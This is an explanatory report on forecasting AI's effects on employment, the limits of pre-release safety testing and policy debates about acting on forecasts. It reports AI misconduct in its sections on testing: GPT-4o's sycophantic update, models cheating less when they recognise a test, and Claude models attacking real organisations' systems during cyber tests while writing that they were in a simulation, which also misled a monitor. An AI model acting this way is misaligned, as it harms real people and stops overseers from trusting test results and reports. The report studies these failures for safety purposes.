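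Some evidence points to AI as a cause of the gap in employment between more and less exposed occupations. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and the gap remains after excluding technology firms and computer occupations. But employment in more and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data, which include few very small firms, than in national surveys.

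Education may explain part of the gap too, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18%. It falls to 9% after adjusting for education, and to 8% after adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But if models are especially good at what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and say they have not estimated what AI caused.

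Humlum and Vestergaard knew which people and workplaces had adopted chatbots, so they didn't have to rely on estimates of exposure. Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. Their pay didn't change measurably afterwards, even among those who used a chatbot daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Chatbots also created work, such as checking whether pupils had written their own homework.

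Young people's employment also fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. Young workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and the largest effect compatible with the data would explain only 0.14 points of that.

### Why the results disagree

The three studies contradict each other less than they appear to in the table. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a large change in their employment hardly affects an average for all ages. The change may not appear in unemployment figures either, because graduates who can't find a first job may return to education instead of looking for work. When Anthropic counted new jobs, it found that people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this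 result is only just statistically significant. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones, so they don't cover the effects of later models.

The studies differ on the cause of the fall. The payroll study compares occupations, so anything else that hurt young people's prospects in exposed occupations could look like an effect of AI. The Danish study compares adopters with non-adopters, so it would miss an effect that reached both equally. For example, a company without chatbots might stop hiring juniors because its managers expect to need fewer of them soon. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes and the state of the wider economy as possible explanations.

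### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

In late 2026 the national figures still showed no large loss of jobs. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The US labour force is roughly 170 million, so even if none of the 208,000 had found another job, they would have added only about 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres had risen 319,000 jobs above its trend.

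An employer's stated reason for a layoff is weak evidence of its cause. Managers who hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to cite AI, because it makes the company look modern rather than badly run. Others cut jobs before AI could do the work. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* describes mass layoffs by companies that expected dramatically higher productivity, with mixed results so far. These workers lost their jobs because of a forecast about AI, whether or not it was correct.

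The count can also be too low, because a company that doesn't replace clerks who leave announces no layoffs. The gap among young Americans arose from this kind of reduced hiring. To establish that AI caused a layoff, researchers would need to check whether a model now does the work, and whether similar companies with the same sales but no AI kept their staff.

### Small effects or delayed effects

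One reading of these records is that AI has had little effect on employment because it doesn't change the need for workers much. The reported saving of 2.2% of hours is small, and people fill the time with other work. Any quick effect of chatbots on pay should have appeared among the heaviest Danish users, but their pay didn't change. Todd, who underestimated models' test scores, correctly agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on employment by now.

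The other reading is that the effects are coming but the data can't show them yet. For almost every task, most people who do it still work without AI, and companies may need years to reorganise their work before they change how many people they employ. The gap among young Americans kept widening until at least mid-2026, while the Danish records end in 2024.

This second reading is hard to refute unless its supporters say when they expect the effects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a timeframe in May 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard report his prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030.

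Total employment will be a poor way to decide between the two readings. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives median forecasts of a 1% rise in US employment by 2027, a 0.5% fall by 2030 and a 4% fall by 2035. A mild recession could easily reduce employment by 0.5% on its own.

Comparisons between groups will be more informative. If AI's effects are delayed, the gap in the payroll data should spread to older workers. In one of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' two samples, employment among people aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed fifth of occupations is already about 7% behind that in the least exposed fifth, though this gap almost disappears after adjusting for education. Unemployment should also rise faster among exposed workers than among others, and Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Danish records for 2025 and 2026 could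 show whether workplaces that adopted chatbots have begun to hire fewer young people than those that didn't.

If none of this happens, the effects could still be delayed for as long as few people use AI for much of their work, so the share of work hours assisted by AI is worth tracking alongside employment. Experts expect that share to reach 18% by 2030. If it does, and the time saved grows in proportion, AI will save about 6% of all work hours. If employment and pay at the companies that use AI most still match those at similar companies by then, it will be much harder to argue that the effects are only delayed.

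## What tests before release miss

When a company tests a model before release, it observes how the model responds to the test queries. If it concludes that the model will behave the same way in use, it is making a forecast, which can be wrong even if every test result is right. People will send far more queries than the testers did, and different ones, and some models now behave differently when they recognise a test.

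### Rare failures in billions of queries

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 queries and it never gives a dangerous answer. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model fails no more than about once in 1,000 queries. A shortcut called the rule of three gives this upper limit as about 3/n after n tests without a failure.

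If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar queries. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a billion queries would produce a million failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't show which. If the model fails once in 100,000 queries, the testers will see no failures 97% of the time, and a billion queries will still produce about 10,000. To rule out a rate above one in a billion with the same confidence, they would need three billion tests without a failure.

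Testers can learn more from each query by choosing ones that are especially likely to cause failures. If their queries are 100 times as likely as ordinary ones to produce a failure, 3,000 clean results are as informative as 300,000 from ordinary queries. But testers rarely know how much more often their queries cause failures than the ones people will send.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

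Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a method for forecasting failures that a test is too small to catch. Because a language model usually chooses each token partly at random, the same query might get 999 refusals and one dangerous answer. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the query many times. They can also look up the probability the model assigns to one particular dangerous answer, which takes much less computation but misses other wordings of the same answer.

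The next step is to rank the queries by this probability and look at the highest values, because a few queries often account for most of the risk. A larger set of queries will usually include worse ones. Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. With the letters simplified, Jones and colleagues' formula is:

−ln(pₙ) = K / n^c

Jones and colleagues find K and c by taking logarithms of both sides of the formula and fitting a straight line to the ten highest values in the test. The formula resembles the scaling laws for training, with the number of queries in place of compute, because developers also calculate a model's loss as −ln(p). They support the formula with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample behave.

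In an invented example, testers try 1,000 queries. They find that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln(p) falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the testers can forecast the rest of the table.

| Number of queries | −ln(p) | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
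|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% (forecast) |

Testers who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no dangerous answer. But a million queries would probably include one that gets a dangerous answer about once in 20 attempts.

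Jones and colleagues found that the chance of getting at least one dangerous answer from many queries could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one. This chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the probability that one query produces a dangerous answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%.

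To check their forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They then divided the queries into small sets to represent tests and large sets to represent real use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. But most of the probabilities were so small that the errors came to less than two percentage points.

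An underestimate is the more dangerous mistake because it could lead a company to release an unsafe model. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test results instead of concentrating on the highest.

The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas a deployment of a billion queries would be a million times larger than a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend that far, but checking would require generating billions of queries, which they consider too expensive.

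The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the queries differ, and they point out that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. Testers must also know which behaviour to measure, so the method can't forecast abilities that people discover only by trying an unusual input.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

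In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The fault was common, but OpenAI released the update with it because none of its tests measured sycophancy.

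Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of general behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people who had the old one. Users seemed to like the new version. However, some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test required for release measured it, and the expert testers had not named it as the problem. OpenAI decided to trust the ratings and release the update.

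ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the problem. Users noticed the change within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

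OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model sycophantic. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward may have encouraged agreement and weakened the main reward signal, which had limited it.

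The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had already encouraged the model to earn. Including more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown whether the answers were good for them. Programmers in METR's study made a similar mistake when they felt faster with AI but took longer.

OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and concluded, with hindsight, that it should have paid more attention to the expert testers. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable such warnings usually are. But delaying this update for another week of testing would probably have done little harm.

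The company added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if it can't measure them exactly and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to conversations with expert testers, and tell users about the known limitations of each update.

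The episode also shows why test queries go out of date. OpenAI acknowledged that users were asking for advice on very personal matters more often than a year earlier. A test based on the previous year's conversations would have included too few of the queries where flattery does the most harm.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a test with realistic queries can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Some models mention it in their chain of thought, the text they write to work through a problem before answering. When a model doesn't mention it, researchers can sometimes still find signs of it in the model's internal activity.

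Models now very commonly consider the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as people intend.

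This figure doesn't measure how much test results differ from real behaviour. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks. If it recognises 96% of tests but acts the same anyway, the testers will measure the correct 10%. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, they will measure only 0.4% (10% of the remaining 4%), which is 25 times too low. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes the same distinction and criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

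Researchers can tell a model that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

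These results come from a few days' work and one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other environments, which were designed to catch cheating, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. A low rate of cheating in tests the model can recognise may therefore be a poor forecast of how honestly it works elsewhere.

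Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a difference in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

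The two studies could be reconciled if peralice's added line, which told the model that somebody was measuring its behaviour, gave away part of the test's purpose. A model may behave more honestly than usual if it correctly guesses that a test is about honesty, but worse than usual if it thinks the same test rewards finishing the task by any means. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model behaves a little worse in real use than in tests.

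### Tests that reached real systems

A model can also treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. A longer account from Anthropic in September added a fourth incident. In the tests, the models had to find a secret piece of data on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

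Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model investigated whether it was using the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was using a complete copy, and broke into a real system. It stopped once it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while uploading malicious software to a public library of programs. Fifteen real systems installed the software, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

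In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It later decided this explanation relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the exercise and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single results from the exercise without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards interpretations that allowed it to continue.

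This makes later tests harder to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In all of these runs the models had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 had made the same judgement during the real incident, when it was wrong, so the judgement doesn't show that the models would behave better in reality. Anthropic also warns that the rates are probably too high, because the program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour.

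In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) recommend that testers treat harmful actions in a test as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

Their recommendation followed a separate incident in UK AISI's own tests. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the incident as one of several across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests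 until it had restricted internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour, though it was common enough to find. Thirteen runs would have had a 95% chance of exposing it at a rate of nine in 43. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added such exercises and expects that other gaps remain.

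There had been one weak warning sign during training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra practice at respecting limits, including tasks where the right response is to give up. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable and, as with GPT-4o, people's preference outweighed the warning sign. Anthropic released that version, and now considers the decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

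### What companies can observe after release

Some faults are easier to find after release. OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's flattery within about two days because it affected ordinary conversations and many users complained. A harm that users don't recognise, or don't want to discuss, can go undetected for much longer. For example, a user may be very satisfied with a chatbot that has encouraged their delusion.

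The relevant evidence is often in private conversations. Companies store many of them but have good reasons to limit who can read them, and they usually can't see how people use freely available models on their own computers. Clio, a system that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets analysts study usage without reading individual conversations. A language model first extracts the topic and other general features of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar conversations, and a language model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts can see a group's description and size only if its conversations come from enough different people.

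A system like this can measure what share of conversations are about relationship problems or fixing code, how uses differ between languages, and which uses are growing. It could have detected the rise in personal advice that OpenAI's tests had not allowed for. But it can't measure how many people followed bad advice or were better off for asking. The minimum group size, which protects privacy, also hides very rare uses, which may cause some of the most serious harms.

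Companies can run a separate search for rare harms by having a model check every conversation, but this can produce far more false alarms than real cases. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a particular harm, and the model finds every case but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations, it will flag 10 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Somebody has to read all the flagged conversations to find the 10, which brings back the privacy problem.

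A monitor can also be misled by the model it is checking. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% after the researchers removed the chain of thought, in which Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation. In an incident involving another model, the chain of thought helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it caused. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

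Companies can also overlook incidents in records they are free to read. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, but not the record of this incident. A later search of about 481 million records found no other incidents as serious as these four. Even where the law requires companies to report serious incidents, they can't report the ones they haven't noticed.

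Even with complete records, it would be hard to tell how much harm a model caused, because once everybody has the same version there is no comparison group. A/B tests provide one by giving similar users different versions at the same time. OpenAI's test before the GPT-4o update could in principle have measured whether people made worse decisions with the new version. But companies mostly record what happens inside their product, such as ratings and how often people return, while people make those decisions elsewhere, and the decisions may take months to turn out badly.

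Few versions of a model remain unchanged for six months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks. The most sycophantic version was in general use for only a few days. A six-month study of ChatGPT's effects on its users would have covered two or three versions. When it was published, readers would have had to forecast how far its results applied to the next version.

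## Whether to act on a forecast or wait for evidence

Because models change so quickly, governments and companies have to make decisions about new ones using evidence about old ones, forecasts, or both.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, explained why such decisions are difficult for any new technology. A new technology is easy to change before many people use it, but at that point nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and organisations depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In Brey's stages, a technology is easiest to control during research and best understood after introduction.

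Suppose a hospital buys a language model to draft clinical notes. At first it could switch to another product in a week, but it has no record of the mistakes the model makes with its patients. Five years later it has that record, but its staff no longer write notes themselves and its billing software relies on the model's format. Dependence can develop faster. About a year after METR's first trial, many programmers refused to do some of their tasks without AI.

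Urueña (2022) notes in *Responsibility through Anticipation?* that writers often wrongly treat Collingridge's dilemma as a problem to overcome. Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to remove it. He advised keeping technologies easy to correct by introducing them in small steps, choosing flexible designs and looking for mistakes before they do much harm. Developers can follow this advice with models that run on their own computers. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, which it couldn't have done if people had already downloaded the model.

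### The dispute over speculative ethics

The best-known objection to Brey's use of forecasts in ethics comes from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised debates about technologies that might never exist, mainly ways of giving people unlimited lifespans or new mental powers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A speculative debate starts from a legitimate conditional statement. If doctors could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder.
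2. People then drop the "if". They say that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, although stopping ageing has become no more likely.
3. Ethical attention is scarce. Time spent on an improbable future is lost to technologies that already affect people, such as the brain implants that doctors use to treat tremors and depression.
4. Ethicists should therefore start from the present and ask how credible researchers' promises are and why anyone should accept them.

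Nordmann accepted some kinds of thinking about the future, such as concern about global warming. People who worried about it had first checked that the trend was real, and they didn't have to assume any scientific breakthroughs. Nordmann also thought one could recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether somebody was already funding research based on it.

One of Nordmann's examples was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2006 claim that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, so people should consider the possibility of having it by then. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not enough reason to prepare for it. That is right as a general rule, because nobody can rule out most imaginable inventions. But human-level AI is no longer a good example. Twenty years after Bostrom's essay, AI systems solve famous problems in mathematics, and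 several companies openly aim to build AI that surpasses people. This future now deserves attention by Nordmann's own test of funded research.

In 2008 another philosopher replied to Nordmann in the same journal, *NanoEthics*, arguing that ethicists should work on whatever matters most, whether or not it is speculative, and that a severe enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. Refusing to discuss unlikely technologies would also leave the scientists developing them without ethical guidance.

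Both positions can be tested on a hypothetical claim from 2021 that if language models could break into computer systems by themselves, developers would have to isolate their tests from the internet. Nordmann's third premise is a reason to work instead on the stereotypes that models were already repeating. Under the reply, developers would compare the cost of isolation with the harm it might prevent. If isolation costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 1,000, it is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, so even a weak forecast can justify a precaution this inexpensive. Stopping the research altogether, at a cost of 500, would need a probability above 50%.

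In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Isolating the models would have been worth the money. But this example is chosen with hindsight, and a fair test would use all the conditional statements that people took seriously in 2021, including those about events that never happened.

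The 2008 reply also supports some of the claims Nordmann was attacking. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives is worth 1,000 lives on average, so an enthusiast for life extension could use the same calculation to demand funding. Answering the enthusiast requires asking how the probability was estimated, so it still matters how speculative a forecast is, even when the stakes are high.

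Urueña offers a different defense of thinking about the future. In later criticisms, Nordmann assumes that anticipation means knowing what will happen, but some exercises explore several possible futures, and others examine the assumptions behind somebody's vision. Urueña thinks the most useful exercises let different groups argue about which futures are plausible and which they want. These discussions may improve a decision, but they don't give a probability to compare with the cost of a precaution.

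### Lazar's technological horizon

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar tried to keep the benefits of looking ahead while avoiding its worst errors. Lazar agrees that people who predict how a technology will change society as a whole are usually wrong. Some forecast, for instance, that AI-generated text and images would by themselves destroy democracy.

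Lazar recommends conditional claims about what could happen if plausible extensions of present systems were used within present institutions. These claims should identify particular hazards and opportunities rather than predict the overall outcome. Lazar calls the limit of what people can reasonably understand in this way the *technological horizon*.

Lazar claims that AI agents will tend to concentrate power further if they become reliable while a few large platform companies still dominate the economy. This is narrower than predicting that agents will end competition on the internet, and it leaves room for other forces that might prevent further concentration. It also suggests where a government could intervene, perhaps by making platforms accept agents that users choose.

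Lazar thinks this work is most useful when progress is fast, inventions reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes differ greatly and people can influence them in advance. The second condition is the most doubtful for AI. A company can send a new model to hundreds of millions of people through a software update, but for almost every work task, most people still don't use AI.

The main difficulty with this approach is deciding what counts as a plausible extension. Lazar considers "transformative AI", which would rapidly change almost every part of society and have abilities that are hard to foresee in detail. Whether it lies within the horizon depends on whether it will resemble today's systems and arrive in a world much like today's. Lazar thinks both are likely enough, but accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

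Lazar supports the first point by predicting that transformative AI will resemble current systems at least as much as DeepSeek's R1, a model from 2025, resembles GPT-2, from 2019. But a similar design does not guarantee similar abilities. For the reasons Ganguli and colleagues gave, even someone who understood GPT-2 perfectly could not have listed what R1 would be able to do. Lazar also says that, before models learned to reason at length, it was plausible to argue that their abilities had an upper limit. A careful person forecasting in 2022 would therefore have expected too little and left out abilities that arrived within three years.

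The second point is difficult because transformative AI, as Lazar defines it, would change the institutions that the method treats as roughly fixed. One could still describe its first effects, but each later effect would depend on how institutions had responded to the earlier ones. Lazar accepts that such work is more likely to be wrong and suggests explaining step by step how society would get from its present state to the new one.

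Forecasts could make the horizon less arbitrary. People could agree, for instance, to prepare for any capability that an expert panel gives at least a 10% chance of arriving within two years. By the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 2025 forecasts, a 10% cut-off would just have included solving a Millennium Prize Problem, which AI did in 2026, while a 20% cut-off would have excluded it. The right cut-off also depends on how bad being unprepared would be, as the 2008 reply to Nordmann implies.

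Lazar also describes a more cautious method, asking whether society should want a company's stated goal. For example, a company that hopes to build superintelligence should be able to explain how voters would keep control of it. Nobody has to forecast that the company will succeed. Nordmann recommended something very similar in 2007.

### Learning from use or acting first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would rather prepare for surprises than forecast them. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from whatever happens. Governments could hire more technical experts, protect whistleblowers and help software companies defend themselves against hacking. These measures would be useful whether AI progress is slow or fast. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences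 for building powerful models because they think licences would concentrate the technology in a few companies and make any failure there more damaging. In May 2026 they were still arguing against extraordinary government intervention, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

One objection to probabilities of AI catastrophe is that a good estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, so the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection applies strongly to the biologists' estimates of epidemic risk, but much less to forecasts of capabilities, which have a record and were well calibrated on average in AI Digest's survey.

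Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a dangerous system's faults to show up in unimportant work before anyone trusts it with important decisions. Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real organisations, which Anthropic had not foreseen in its audits, are evidence against this expectation.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding evidence before acting causes delay, because much of the evidence will not appear by itself. Companies hold a lot of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms, such as subtle bias, are also harder to measure than others.

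There may be no evidence of a new kind of accident until it happens. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. Nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety, because they rule out only a failure rate above about 28%, with 95% confidence.

Companies may also benefit from delay. In 1965, a doctor testifying about tobacco told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues find the same argument in recent debates about AI. Their examples show that a demand for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not how often this happens. They chose cases where the harm turned out to be real, such as tobacco and climate change, and don't compare them with suspected harms that further research ruled out.

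Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers do their work. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while a duty to register them or report incidents is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce evidence and usually cost little.

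Casper and colleagues name Narayanan and Kapoor among those who ask for evidence first, but Narayanan and Kapoor also support what they call "evidence-seeking policies", including mandatory reports of harmful events. The disagreement is about whether governments should restrict models before there is strong evidence of harm.

Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The previous edition of their report, in a passage reproduced in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities advanced suddenly. Collingridge was concerned with technologies that become hard to change, but in the evidence dilemma laws can become hard to change too. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend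 either acting early or waiting.

Several AI companies have adopted a compromise known as if-then commitments. A company promises to add particular safeguards if its models reach a stated level of capability. The wording resembles the pattern that Nordmann criticised, but the company treats the capability as hypothetical and acts only after observing it. This works only if the company's tests detect the capability in time.

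Evidence from use may come too late to help. Bowman (2023) points out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that people discovered only months after GPT-3's wide release that it could solve harder problems when asked to write out its reasoning. Bowman also warns that some risks, such as help with unconventional weapons or models that strategically seek power, may be impossible to mitigate adequately if people discover them only after release.

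### How much it costs to wait

Waiting can be worthwhile. For example, a precaution might cost $10 and prevent $100 of harm that otherwise has a 20% chance of happening. Acting now costs $10, while never acting costs $20 on average. The third option is to wait until it is clear whether the harm will happen, then pay for the precaution only if it is needed.

If 30 of the 100 is already lost by the time the evidence arrives, waiting leads to a loss of 30 + 10 = 40 when the danger is real and no loss when it isn't. The probability that the danger is real is 0.2, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the 10 lost by acting now. If 50 is already lost, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so acting now is better. The two options break even when 40 is already lost, because 0.2 × 50 = 10.

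More generally, if the danger has probability p, the precaution costs c and the loss before discovery is x, the expected cost of waiting is p(x + c). This equals c, the cost of acting now, when x = c(1 − p)/p. If the precaution costs 10, the break-even value of x changes quickly with p.

| Probability that the danger is real | Loss before discovery at which the options break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
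| 20% | 40 |
| 30% | 23 |
| 50% | 10 |

If the probability is below 10%, the precaution costs more than the average harm it would prevent, so it isn't worth taking in advance. Someone who expects to discover the truth after losing 30 should wait if the probability is 20% and act now if it is 30%. Few people could defend choosing one of those probabilities over the other for an AI catastrophe, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. But a government that waits without giving a probability is still betting that the danger is unlikely or that it will find out early.

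The example depends on several assumptions:

- The precaution works completely and costs the same whenever it starts. Collingridge would expect it to cost more later. If the price rises to 30, waiting costs 12 even when only 30 is already lost. For the harms that Bowman describes, a late precaution doesn't work at all, so waiting costs the full 20.
- Waiting always reveals the truth. If people overlook a real danger a quarter of the time and then suffer the whole harm, waiting costs 11 instead of 8.
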